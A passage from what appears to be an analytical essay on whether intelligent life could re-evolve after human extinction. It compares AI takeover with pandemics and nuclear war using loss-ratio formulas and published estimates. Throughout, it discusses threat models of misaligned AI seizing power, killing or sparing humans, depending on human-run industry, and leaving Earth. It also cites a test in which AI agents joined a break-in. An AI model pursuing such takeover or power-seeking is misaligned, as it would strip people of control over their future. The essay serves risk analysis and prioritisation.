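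The relevant figures for re-evolution are plex's 0.1 per cent and Cotton-Barratt's 1 per cent. Both are guesses, and neither is the chance that another intelligent species would evolve, because an AI that kept the forests might still prevent that. Human conservationists mostly try to keep existing species as they are, and an AI with the same aim might stop every lineage from evolving further.

### When some people survive

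Greenblatt objected to plex's post on the grounds that an AI takeover would probably not kill everyone. He gave his reasons in 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and counts it as extinction if it leaves every human dead within 300 years. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction.

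Greenblatt's argument depends on an AI losing very little by keeping people alive. An AI that planned to spread through space would lose some resources with any delay, because the expanding universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Greenblatt thinks protecting people would delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, so it would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued similarly that harvesting the biosphere for energy would speed an AI up only slightly, so even a tiny preference about humanity, for or against, would matter more.

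Greenblatt estimates about an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either for its own reasons or because it expected a reward from others who cared about humans, such as aliens it met later. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, rival AIs might be competing for resources, or the AI might never get around to it. Together these figures imply roughly a 70 per cent chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15 per cent chance that industrial growth kills everyone. He adds about 4 percentage points for an AI that actively wants people dead and about 5 for killing during the takeover itself.

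The 85 per cent is the weakest of these numbers. One reader of the notes put it at 10 to 15 per cent at most, because he thought training that made an AI care about humans in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover. Another critic pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe is still about a galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI willing to give up a small share of its resources however rich it became. He said people often behave this way, and even those who care mostly about the total amount of good in the universe would be unlikely to kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That is true of people but weak evidence about AIs, which have a very different origin.

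In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks that a takeover would kill either very few people or nearly all of them, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard. He gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, but no separate figure for extinction. He expects a takeover to kill about 89 per cent of people on average.

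By Greenblatt's figures, an AI would kill everyone in about a quarter of takeovers, so the comparison with a pathogen that kills everyone applies only to those. In the rest, humans survive, and their main loss is control over the future. Soares replied that he and Greenblatt seemed to agree that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best make humans something like zoo animals. If the AI's control did end, the survivors could rebuild in thousands of years, while another species would need millions to evolve.

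People might also survive the loss of other species. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in shelters, because shelters take fewer resources than preserving the planet. He adds that it might instead scan their brains and run them as computer programs, which would take even fewer. If the people in the shelters later died out, no other large animals would remain from which a successor could evolve. An AI could therefore destroy the chance of re-evolution without causing human extinction.

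### An AI that cannot run without people

An AI that killed everyone too early would destroy itself, as explained in a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. Data centres need electricity from a grid that people run and repair. Their chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job.

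In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described a "completely self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It consists of AI systems and the robots, mines, chip factories and power plants that support them, and it could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities this would take.

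The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long periods or reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent the computers. These limits concern software, and they are shrinking quickly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a test at OpenAI in 2026 during which about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

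The physical limits have changed much less. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still stop its output entirely, however much machinery they left behind. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first keep a sector barely going by themselves. She thinks AI research might be close to adequacy, but that producing the chips and power AI runs on is further off because it takes many more physical skills. She guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people.

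*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI systems could close this gap by designing robots and managing the human workers who build the first ones. Later robots could then make more robots, power plants and chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates how long this would take with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

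Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Lee argues that physical machines always take longer to develop than people expect. Six years earlier he had thought small delivery robots would soon be everywhere, and they still were not. No robot hand yet matches a human one, and a robot that needs weekly repairs is of little use where nobody can repair it. Cotra thinks poor control software holds robots back more than poor hardware does, and that the software is improving fast. If her median estimate is right, an AI that killed everyone after about 2036 could probably carry on without people, but if Lee's is right, it could not do so until the 2070s.

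If the AI could not sustain itself, Earth would soon have no working AI. In online debates, one participant argued that an AI with a single solar-powered chip and a remotely operated robot could scavenge parts and build more robots. Another replied that the equipment would wear out within weeks or months without modern industry. A single successful recovery anywhere would be enough for an AI to return. But if every machine failed, the event would be a passive catastrophe from then on, and evolution would have the same chance of producing intelligent life again as after a pandemic or war that did the same damage.

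An AI too weak to maintain itself might also be too weak to kill everybody. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, describes how he and two colleagues looked for ways an AI could cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To kill the survivors, the AI would have to reach isolated groups and keep working after society had begun to collapse. An AI that broke down before reaching them would probably leave survivors.

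For everyone to die and the AI to fail as well, the weapon would have to finish killing people without the AI's help. Vermeer found two candidates. One is a combination of pathogens designed to kill nearly everyone, though it would still have to reach people who had isolated themselves. The other is a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far more potent than CO2, which is less than the mass of plastic people make each year. These gases could make all of Earth too hot for humans and would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The heat would probably kill most other large animals too, so a new intelligent species would have to evolve from smaller ones. The gases would be gone long before that happened.

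An AI with long-term goals has good reason to avoid this outcome. AI Impacts argues that it would have to practise making chips and running a power grid before it could be confident of surviving alone, and that people would notice this more easily than a lie. The AI could persuade or force the necessary workers to help, although it would need the cooperation of people all over the world. Such a takeover would leave humans alive until the AI no longer needed them. But an AI might also overrate its own skills, or not care whether it survived. Levin expects irrational behaviour in some cases, since today's systems usually defy people after lapsing into something like delusion or malice rather than after careful calculation.

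Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model of two populations, humans and AI systems, to study a slower version of the same dependence. Some AI systems spend resources on helping people, while others use everything to copy themselves, which harms people. Failures sometimes strike many AI systems at once. If AI systems can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population can restore fewer of them, so their numbers also fall and they do less harm. In the model, AI then never drives the human population to zero. This protection can disappear once AI systems can restore themselves and grow without human help. The result assumes that both populations grow and decline gradually, so it doesn't cover an AI that releases a pathogen.

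### Weapons without a takeover

People could use AI to design a weapon that killed everyone, without any AI seeking power. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts catastrophes that kill all or almost all humans by who intended to kill: a state, an institution such as a company, individuals, an AI, or nobody. The first three classes cover misuse by people.

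Misuse is the AI catastrophe most likely to allow intelligent life to evolve again. If a small group released an AI-designed pathogen today and it killed everyone, the power stations would stop within weeks, and so would the AI. AI would have been as much a cause of the deaths as in a takeover, but no AI would remain to prevent recovery. In the footnote allowing for exceptions, plex mentions extreme misuse for the same reason.

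Misuse could also leave active machines behind, because it could happen after machines could run industry by themselves. In one scenario, Critch and Tsimerman imagine robotics companies whose fleets mine materials and build more robots without outside help. One company, at war with its government, vaccinates its own staff and releases lethal pathogens that kill most humans. If the staff died too, the robots might go on mining and building for as long as their last instructions required. In the scenario where nobody intends to kill, machines gradually become the main producers and consumers, solar panels replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. The industry that caused their deaths would still be growing. The chance of re-evolution depends on which machines are still running after a catastrophe, though sorting catastrophes by intention is useful for preventing them.

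### An AI that leaves Earth

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, questions the assumption that a powerful AI would want Earth. He starts from a model in which an AI faces some chance of being switched off in every period. It can end that risk by fighting humans and accepting a one-time loss, and the more it cares about the distant future, the more attractive the fight becomes. Potapov adds the option of cooperating with people while building an industry elsewhere, perhaps on Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and many metals. Each stage would make the AI less dependent on equipment that humans control, so the chance of being switched off would fall without a fight. An early war would cut the AI off from factories it still needed.

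He thinks the project could take anywhere from several decades to a century. His argument is qualitative, and he doesn't claim that it makes an AI benevolent. No present system could carry out the project. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), nothing people have sent into space can replicate or repair itself without supplies from Earth, and no AI has run an off-world facility for decades on its own. An AI that could do so could probably also run factories on Earth without people, so it would be in little danger of the breakdown that would follow if an AI killed everyone too early.

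In Potapov's scenario the AI leaves without killing anyone, so re-evolution would matter only if something else killed humanity later. An AI might also kill everyone and then leave, but Earth would be safe only if every AI left it alone. Greenblatt observes that if several AIs held power and only some of them wanted rapid industrial growth, the growth would happen unless the others fought it or negotiated limits. The AI's structures in space would also have to let enough sunlight reach Earth. If they did, a successor could evolve, build cities and launch rockets, but the AI would already control the rest of the solar system, so the successor might never have more than one planet.

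### Humans could foreclose a successor too

A commenter on Harling's 2020 post pointed out that people could lock themselves into a future far worse than the best one open to them. Harling agreed, and added that a "locked-in" totalitarian regime would probably prevent other intelligent life from evolving, just as a misaligned AI would. Finnveden and colleagues' argument about preserving goals also applies to such a regime, since a human ruler could have AI systems enforce a set of laws long after the ruler's death.

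A lasting human civilisation that farmed the land, kept wild animals in reserves and controlled the supply of metal and fuel would leave no room for a second technological species, even if its people were not cruel and never thought about the matter. Losing a possible successor would be minor if the human future went well, but a permanent bad regime would remove both the good human future and the chance that another species might do better.

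Whether another intelligent species could evolve therefore depends on whether a catastrophe leads to lasting control, not on whether AI kills everyone. A regime that ruled for a billion years could rule out a successor without killing anyone, while an AI that killed everyone and then ran out of working chips could leave the possibility open. Even lasting control can leave it open if those in charge want it to. The commenter imagined that humanity might come to value nature's freedom so highly that it permanently became a caretaker, disturbing Earth as little as possible and never spreading to the stars. Ord calls such a future a "desired dystopia" because the people in it are content although they could have had something far better. Another intelligent species might still evolve under those caretakers, while humans were still alive.

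## How much worse does this make AI takeover than other routes to extinction?

How much extra harm an AI does by ruling out a successor depends on four quantities. Set the scale so that the future humans would have if they escaped the catastrophe is worth 1 on average, and a future with nobody in it is worth 0. Then let

- *r* be the chance that intelligent life re-evolves after a passive catastrophe kills every human;
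- *s* be the successor's chance of surviving its own dangers, as a fraction of ours;
- *v* be the worth of its future, if it survives, compared with a human one;
- *a* be the worth of whatever the AI does with the resources it controls.

The second quantity, *s*, is a fraction of our own chance of survival because humans who escaped one catastrophe would still face others. If a successor were as likely as humans to survive, *s* would be 1, even if both would probably destroy themselves.

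A passive extinction leaves a future worth *rsv* on average, so it destroys 1 − *rsv*. A takeover that kills everyone and completely forecloses a successor destroys 1 − *a*. Dividing one loss by the other gives

loss ratio = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *rsv*).

The table assumes that the AI does nothing of value, so *a* is 0. The last column gives one set of inputs that would produce each row.

| *rsv* | Loss from a passive extinction | Loss ratio | Inputs that would give it |
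|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | A 40 per cent chance of a successor, with *s* and *v* at one half |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 | The Metaculus forecasters' 40 per cent, with *s* and *v* at 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | Greenblatt's first estimate, with *s* and *v* at 1 |
| 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 2,000 | Grilo's estimate, with *s* and *v* at 1 |

The top three rows are much closer to one another than to the last, which requires near certainty about every input. If a successor were half as likely as humans to survive, the ratio could never exceed 2, even if re-evolution were guaranteed. Uncertainty also lowers the ratio. Someone who thinks Grilo's figure and a zero chance of re-evolution are equally likely should average the two losses, which gives a loss of about 0.5 and a ratio of about 2. Averaging the two ratios instead would give about 1,000 and greatly overstate the difference.

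The formula leaves out the deaths of the people now alive. Giving those deaths separate weight adds the same amount to both losses. If they count for 1 per cent as much as the whole human future, the bottom ratio falls from 2,000 to about 96, while the others barely change.

A takeover also might not prevent a successor from evolving, since an AI could break down or leave Earth alone. If a takeover that kills everyone prevents a successor with probability *f*, and otherwise leaves the same chances as a pandemic, the ratio becomes *f* times the figure in the table, plus 1 − *f*. When *f* is one half, a ratio of 5 falls to 3, and a ratio of 1.7 falls to about 1.3.

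An AI takeover does less harm than the pandemic if the AI's future is worth more than the expected value of a successor's. For example, if *r* and *s* are 0.8 and *v* is 0.5, the successor's expected value, *rsv*, is 0.32. If the AI's future is worth 0.4, the ratio of the two harms is 0.6 ÷ 0.68, or 0.88, so the takeover does about 12 per cent less harm.

### Reworking Ord's odds

How much harm a catastrophe does is only half of a ranking, because a likely catastrophe can deserve more attention than a worse one that will almost certainly never happen. Harling combined the two by multiplying the chance of each disaster by the chance that no successor follows it. In his example, a pathogen had a 1 per cent chance of striking within a century and an asteroid a 0.01 per cent chance, so the pathogen was 100 times as likely. After he multiplied by his made-up 70 and 95 per cent chances of no successor,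 the figures were 0.7 and 0.0095 per cent, and the pathogen was about 74 times as important. (He first wrote 0.095 per cent and concluded that the gap had shrunk to about 7 times, until a reader found the misplaced decimal point.)

He then applied the method to the odds in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. The next table repeats the calculation with three of the values of *rsv* above. It assumes that each catastrophe causes human extinction, that the AI's future has no value and that the AI always prevents a successor from evolving. Each figure is the average percentage of the human future lost.

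| Catastrophe | No successor possible | *rsv* = 0.1 | *rsv* = 0.4 | *rsv* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Nuclear war | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| AI's loss as a multiple of the pandemics' | 3 | 3.3 | 5 | 15 |

AI was already first, so the order is the same in every column. Nuclear war would harm other species more than a pathogen would, so its *rsv* should be lower, but that would hardly affect the order. Even if no successor could follow a nuclear war, pandemics would drop below it only if *rsv* after a pandemic were above 0.97.

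One reader of Harling's post tried a cruder calculation, which assumed that a new intelligent species would arise every 500 million years and face Ord's overall existential risk of about 16 per cent each time. This lowered the total risk to between 9.8 and 12 per cent. He warned others not to take the result seriously. The calculation also assumed that no catastrophe, including an AI takeover, would make a new species less likely to evolve. If an AI takeover always prevents a new species from evolving, the total risk cannot fall below the 10 per cent that comes from AI.

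Ord's odds also cover existential catastrophes other than extinction, such as takeovers that leave people alive but powerless and collapses from which civilisation never recovers. When another reader pointed this out, Harling agreed that he had confused extinction with existential catastrophe. The difference matters little for the AI row, since an AI that kept a few people alive would still hold the Earth that a successor needed. It matters more for the pandemics row, because a successor can't simply take the place of humans who are still there. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's request that readers take only "the right order of magnitude" from his figures. Multiplying one of them by 0.6 changes it by less than that imprecision.

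Ord has not published new odds. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said none of his numbers had moved far. He thought climate risk was down and nuclear risk was up, since Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in February 2026. For pandemics and AI, he saw some changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it. AI risk was lower because the newest systems had been trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and so already contained a great deal of information about human values, and because governments had begun to pay attention. It was higher because the largest companies in the world had started to race one another. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said AI systems that improve themselves probably won't set off an explosion in ability.

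Other people's estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than any of these adjustments. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes a study in which 89 people, some with strong forecasting records and others experts, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38 per cent. Irving's figure is about 130 times as high, though he gives no end date. The newspaper also quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who writes in her book *Prophecy* that such predictions vary widely because "we are clueless", although she thinks the low figure is probably nearer the truth. With Irving's odds, AI ranks above pandemics whether or not intelligence re-evolves.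 With 0.38 per cent for AI and Ord's 1 in 30 for pandemics, pandemics rank higher unless *rsv* is above about 0.89.

### Human survivors count for more than successors

A pandemic or a war may leave people who could rebuild, and that possibility reduces the expected loss far more than re-evolution does. Suppose that 1,000 engineered pandemics each kill at least 99 per cent of people. Everyone dies in 10 of them, and in the other 990 the survivors eventually build a civilisation as good as the one that fell. The survivors reduce the average loss of the human future from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. A possible successor with an *rsv* of 0.4 after the 10 extinctions would reduce it further, to 0.6 per cent.

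The 10 in 1,000 is only an illustration, but there are reasons to think extinction is rare among such disasters. Ord said in his talk that scientists know of no pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, though he expected the arsenals to grow. According to Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks the remaining warheads could kill about half of humanity, mostly through nuclear winter and famine. He also doubts that a pandemic could cause extinction, since a virus that kills quickly has less chance to spread. That limit is weaker for designed pathogens, because their makers could give them a long symptomless period or release several at once.

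Grilo goes much further and puts the chance that a nuclear war causes extinction at about 6 in a trillion per year. Over a century, that is more than a million times lower than Ord's 1 in 1,000, though Ord's figure also covers unrecovered collapse. Nobody has observed a full-scale nuclear war, and even a small chance that Grilo's model is wrong would outweigh its estimate. But even if his figure is wrong, human survival matters more than re-evolution as long as most such wars would leave somebody alive.

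Survivors might also fail to rebuild, or might rebuild something worse. Someone who expects intelligence to re-evolve from chimpanzees should find a permanent failure hard to believe, because the survivors would already have human brains, language and fire, and would have the same hundreds of millions of years. A worse rebuilt society is easier to imagine. If the survivors' future were worth 10 per cent less on average, the average loss across the 1,000 pandemics would rise from 1 per cent of the human future's value to 10.9 per cent, and 9.9 points of that would come from the 990 pandemics that some people survive.

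Survivors make much less difference after a takeover. Greenblatt estimates that about three-quarters of AI takeovers would leave some people alive, but those people would not control what happened next. If 1,000 takeovers each killed 99 per cent of people, nearly all of the future's value would be lost in every one, at least if *a* is set at 0. The takeovers would be 100 times as bad as 1,000 equally deadly pandemics whose survivors recovered fully, or about 167 times as bad once re-evolution is counted. Most of the difference between a takeover and a pandemic therefore comes from the loss of human control. Re-evolution adds to it only in the rare pandemics that leave no survivors.

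### What an AI might make of the future

Setting *a* at 0 makes sense for Bostrom's example of an AI that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, but less sense for an AI that builds a society with experiences and projects of its own. Whether that society would count as a replacement for ours depends on the definition of human civilisation. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, define it as any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by robots. By that definition, an AI's society could continue human civilisation, but one founded by the descendants of baboons could not.

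In 2018, Christiano called an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. On the scale used here, *a* must be at least 0.9 to meet that standard if nothing follows extinction. If something might follow, the gamble is worth a little more and the standard rises. With an *rsv* of 0.4, *a* would have to be at least 0.94.

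Christiano rejected the common feeling that humanity should be glad of whatever its AI descendants choose to do, much as parents hope their children will choose for themselves. He thought it just as accurate to compare an AI with a corporation, and asked whether anyone would be happy to see an automated PepsiCo spread through the universe, maximising something like profit. He also separated the question of whether an AI can suffer or flourish from whether it wants good things. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice to run the galaxy. He worried that companies would make AI systems that are very good at seeming sympathetic, and that people would then confuse the two questions.

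But he also thought some unaligned AIs could be good successors. His main example was an AI that engineers produced by simulating Earth until evolution gave rise to a civilisation inside the simulation. He saw no reason why the fine details of the simulation should make its inhabitants worth much less than we are. This AI would in effect be a successor species that evolved in a computer, so someone who would be happy for the descendants of lizards to inherit Earth, as Christiano said he would, should also value its future highly. Companies don't build AI this way, however, so the example shows only that *a* can be high for some possible AI.

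When asked for a number, Christiano guessed that choosing a good successor could recover 25 per cent of the value that people lose by building an unaligned AI, though he said more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90 per cent. With *a* at 0.25, the ratios in the first table become 0.83, 1.25, 3.75 and 1,500. The takeover is then less bad than the pandemic in the first row, and with *a* at 0.9 it is less bad in the first three rows. He still much preferred aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before doing anything irreversible.

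People who replied to him in 2018 disagreed about whether *a* could be negative. One commenter feared that an AI indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of worker minds that felt pain, because pain guides behaviour efficiently. If that future were as bad as the human one is good, *a* would be −1, and every ratio in the first table would double. Another wrote that paperclips were "not really that bad", since humanity would have left a permanent mark despite going extinct.

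The forum post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* defends higher values of *a*. It traces low ones partly to the paperclip stereotype, citing a Twitter poll by its author. Another argument is that even if unaligned AIs were only 70 per cent likely to be conscious, that would not settle how much their future is worth, because they might also be more conscious than humans or care more about the general good, which few people make their main aim. A critic replying to the post expected people who reflected carefully to become more altruistic, but conceded that none of his points made a clear and strong case that an unaligned AI's future would be worth less.

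However, the AIs in question would have killed everyone, which is evidence about their values. If Greenblatt is right that a slight motive is usually enough for an AI to keep people alive, most AIs that care about other minds would not cause human extinction, so the AIs that do cause it would be disproportionately indifferent or hostile. Their own lives might still be valuable, but the estimate of *a* should be lower for them than for unaligned AIs in general.

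The value could still be 1 or more. One participant in a forum debate observed that humans have wiped out many species without ruining the future, and suggested that an AI more capable than humans might do the same to us at no great loss. This assumes that a more capable AI would also put its abilities to better use, which Christiano's corporation example was meant to call into question. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out that people who think nature contains more suffering than happiness may welcome the end of all life on Earth, and may regret a human extinction that leaves nature intact if only humans could have ended the suffering. For them, the empty world that the formula scores at 0 is better than the one left after the pandemic.

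### If aliens would use what we leave

If nobody from Earth ever settled the galaxies within reach, aliens might. They are a second possible replacement for humanity, in case no successor evolves on Earth. The loss from human extinction would then depend on what other civilisations would do with what *Are existential risks just about humanity?* calls "our part" of the universe.

To allow for aliens, Greenblatt halved his estimate of the chance that nobody would use the resources humans left behind. Suppose, as he did, that aliens have a 50 per cent chance of arriving. Suppose also that they would use the resources as well as we would, that a successor has a 40 per cent chance of arising, and that *s* and *v* are 1. After a pandemic, the chance that no one makes good use of the resources is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If an AI spread through space and shut the aliens out, everything would be lost.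 That makes takeover about 3.3 times as bad as a pandemic, compared with 1.7 times without aliens.

If the AI never left the solar system, aliens could use the rest of space after the takeover just as they could after the pandemic. Both losses would halve, and the ratio would return to 1.7. So aliens make takeover worse relative to the pandemic only if the AI displaces them. Human descendants would displace them too, so losing a human future is a smaller loss if aliens would otherwise use the same galaxies.

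One forum participant worked through a fuller version using guesses he admitted were wild. He valued each year of a human future at 1, of another Earth species' future at 0.7 and of an alien future at 0.2, and assumed the universe would be usable for 100 billion years. He thought a new intelligent species would take half a billion years to appear on Earth and aliens would take 50 billion. On those figures, an event that kills only humans loses about 30 billion of the human future's 100 billion units of value. One that kills all life on Earth loses 90 billion (he wrote 95, but his own figures give 90), and one that makes the whole reachable universe worthless loses all 100 billion. He concluded that an AI catastrophe of the last kind matters about three times as much as a disaster that kills only humans. Wiping out the aliens adds only about 10 billion to the loss, because he assumes they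 come late and values their future at little.

Like Greenblatt, he treats the two replacements as independent, although both are less likely if the step from clever animals to civilisation is hard. Suppose the step is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, a successor has a 90 per cent chance of arising and aliens a 60 per cent chance; if it is hard, the chances are 5 and 10 per cent. The average chance that neither appears is then about 45 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2.2. Averaging each replacement's chances first and then treating the two as independent would give 34 per cent and overstate the ratio as 2.9.

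A reader of Harling's post argued that if evolution can easily produce human-level intelligence, engineers can probably build it more easily too, so evidence for re-evolution should raise the estimated risk from AI. AI would then rise in the ranking for two reasons, because other extinctions would be less final and takeover would be more likely. The inference was reasonable in 2020, but it adds little now, because the abilities of AI systems are much better evidence of how hard such systems are to build than anything biologists can infer from chimpanzees.

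### The cost of waiting

A successor would start later and so could reach less of the universe. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves today can never reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. Measured in today's distances, that limit moves inward by about one light-year every year. Volume scales with the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or 1 part in 5.5 billion, each year. The table shows how much value would be lost through longer delays, assuming that the value of a civilisation's future is proportional to the number of galaxies it can reach.

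| Wait for a successor | Why that length | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million years | Upper estimate of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split | 0.15 per cent |
| 66 million years | Time since the last great asteroid impact | 1.2 per cent |
| 132 million years | Grilo's average wait | 2.4 per cent |
| 500 million years | Short estimate of the habitable window | 8.7 per cent |
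| 1 billion years | Long estimate of the habitable window | 17 per cent |

For most purposes, the losses from delay are small. With an *rsv* of 0.4, a wait of 500 million years lowers the loss ratio from 1.7 to 1.6. Delay matters much more when a successor is almost certain to arise. Grilo's 1 in 2,000 chance that no successor arises gave a ratio of 2,000, but a successor that arrives after 132 million years will have missed 2.4 per cent of the galaxies, which lowers the ratio to about 40.

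The delay matters more to people who don't expect anyone to leave Earth. A successor that arrived 132 million years into a billion-year habitable window would miss 13 per cent of the available time, and Grilo's ratio would fall to between 7 and 8. People who give less weight to welfare in the far future would consider the delay an even greater loss, but they would also care less about extinction.

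Harling suggested treating every disaster as a delay. In his model, current life on Earth is some number of centuries away from safety, and the planet has about 6 million centuries left. Each disaster either adds to the time life needs to reach safety or ends any chance of reaching it. A nuclear war that humans survived might add a few centuries, and the loss of humans alone might add perhaps 80,000, if another ape evolved as fast as we did. He concluded that extinction and lesser catastrophes differ only in how long they set life back. In his model, AI takeover is the disaster most likely to end life's chance of reaching safety.

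### What changes for spending

A donor can use *rsv* to discount the value of preventing extinctions that AI doesn't cause. With an *rsv* of 0.4, preventing a pandemic that kills everyone is worth 0.6 times as much as preventing an AI takeover that kills everyone and prevents a successor from arising. If $1 million spent on biosecurity lowers the chance of a pandemic extinction by twice as much as the same sum spent on AI safety lowers the chance of such a takeover, biosecurity still does 1.2 times as much good after the discount. AI safety does more good only if biosecurity's reduction in probability per dollar is less than 1.7 times as large, where 1.7 is the loss ratio.

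Differences in what money can achieve may easily be larger than that. Ord reported that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field, and that experts were leaving for other careers. When a field loses that much funding, the next donation may retain people whose work would otherwise stop. Whether it does depends on organisations and treaties, and the chance of re-evolution doesn't affect it.

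The discount also applies only to the part of a programme's value that comes from preventing total extinction. Ord favours cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens in waste water. Both would help against ordinary flu, engineered diseases and pandemics that leave survivors. If a tenth of a programme's value came from preventing extinction, an *rsv* of 0.4 would reduce its total value by 4 per cent.

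Some spending reduces the risk of both AI takeover and pandemics. An AI might use a pathogen to take over, so defences against disease would make some takeovers harder. Ord also warned that language models could make it easier for malicious people to learn how to engineer a pathogen, in which case controls on those models would lower pandemic risk too. Ranking one danger above the other gives no reason to move money that reduces both.

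Harling's suggestion to give nuclear war more weight relative to engineered diseases would make little difference to spending. If *rsv* were 0.4 after a pandemic and 0.05 after a nuclear war, the weight of nuclear risk relative to pandemic risk would rise by a factor of 1.6. Ord's odds put pandemics ahead by a factor of 33, so they would still rank above nuclear war.

Baum and colleagues list five priorities that a person who valued all welfare equally, whenever it occurs, might adopt: preventing extinction, preventing a permanent loss of advanced civilisation, speeding up beneficial technology, speeding up the settlement of space, and improving life now. Which should come first depends on the facts. For example, preventing extinction should come first if nothing else could change the long-term future, and settling space should come first if people could do it before a catastrophe or a technological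 breakthrough. A good chance that intelligent life would evolve again weakens the case for preventing extinction, unless the cause of extinction would stay in control. It leaves largely intact the case for preventing a permanent loss of advanced civilisation, which includes AI takeover even when people survive.

The third priority, speeding up technology, becomes riskier if the technology is AI. A society that rushed to build AI to escape pandemics sooner would lower the risk of a loss that a successor might partly make up for, but raise the risk of one that probably nobody could. If a faster programme lowered the chance of extinction by pandemic by 1 percentage point and raised the chance of takeover by 0.7, the programme would look worthwhile to someone who treated the two as equally bad. With an *rsv* of 0.4, the 1-point reduction would be worth only 0.6 points of takeover risk, so the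 programme would do more harm than good.
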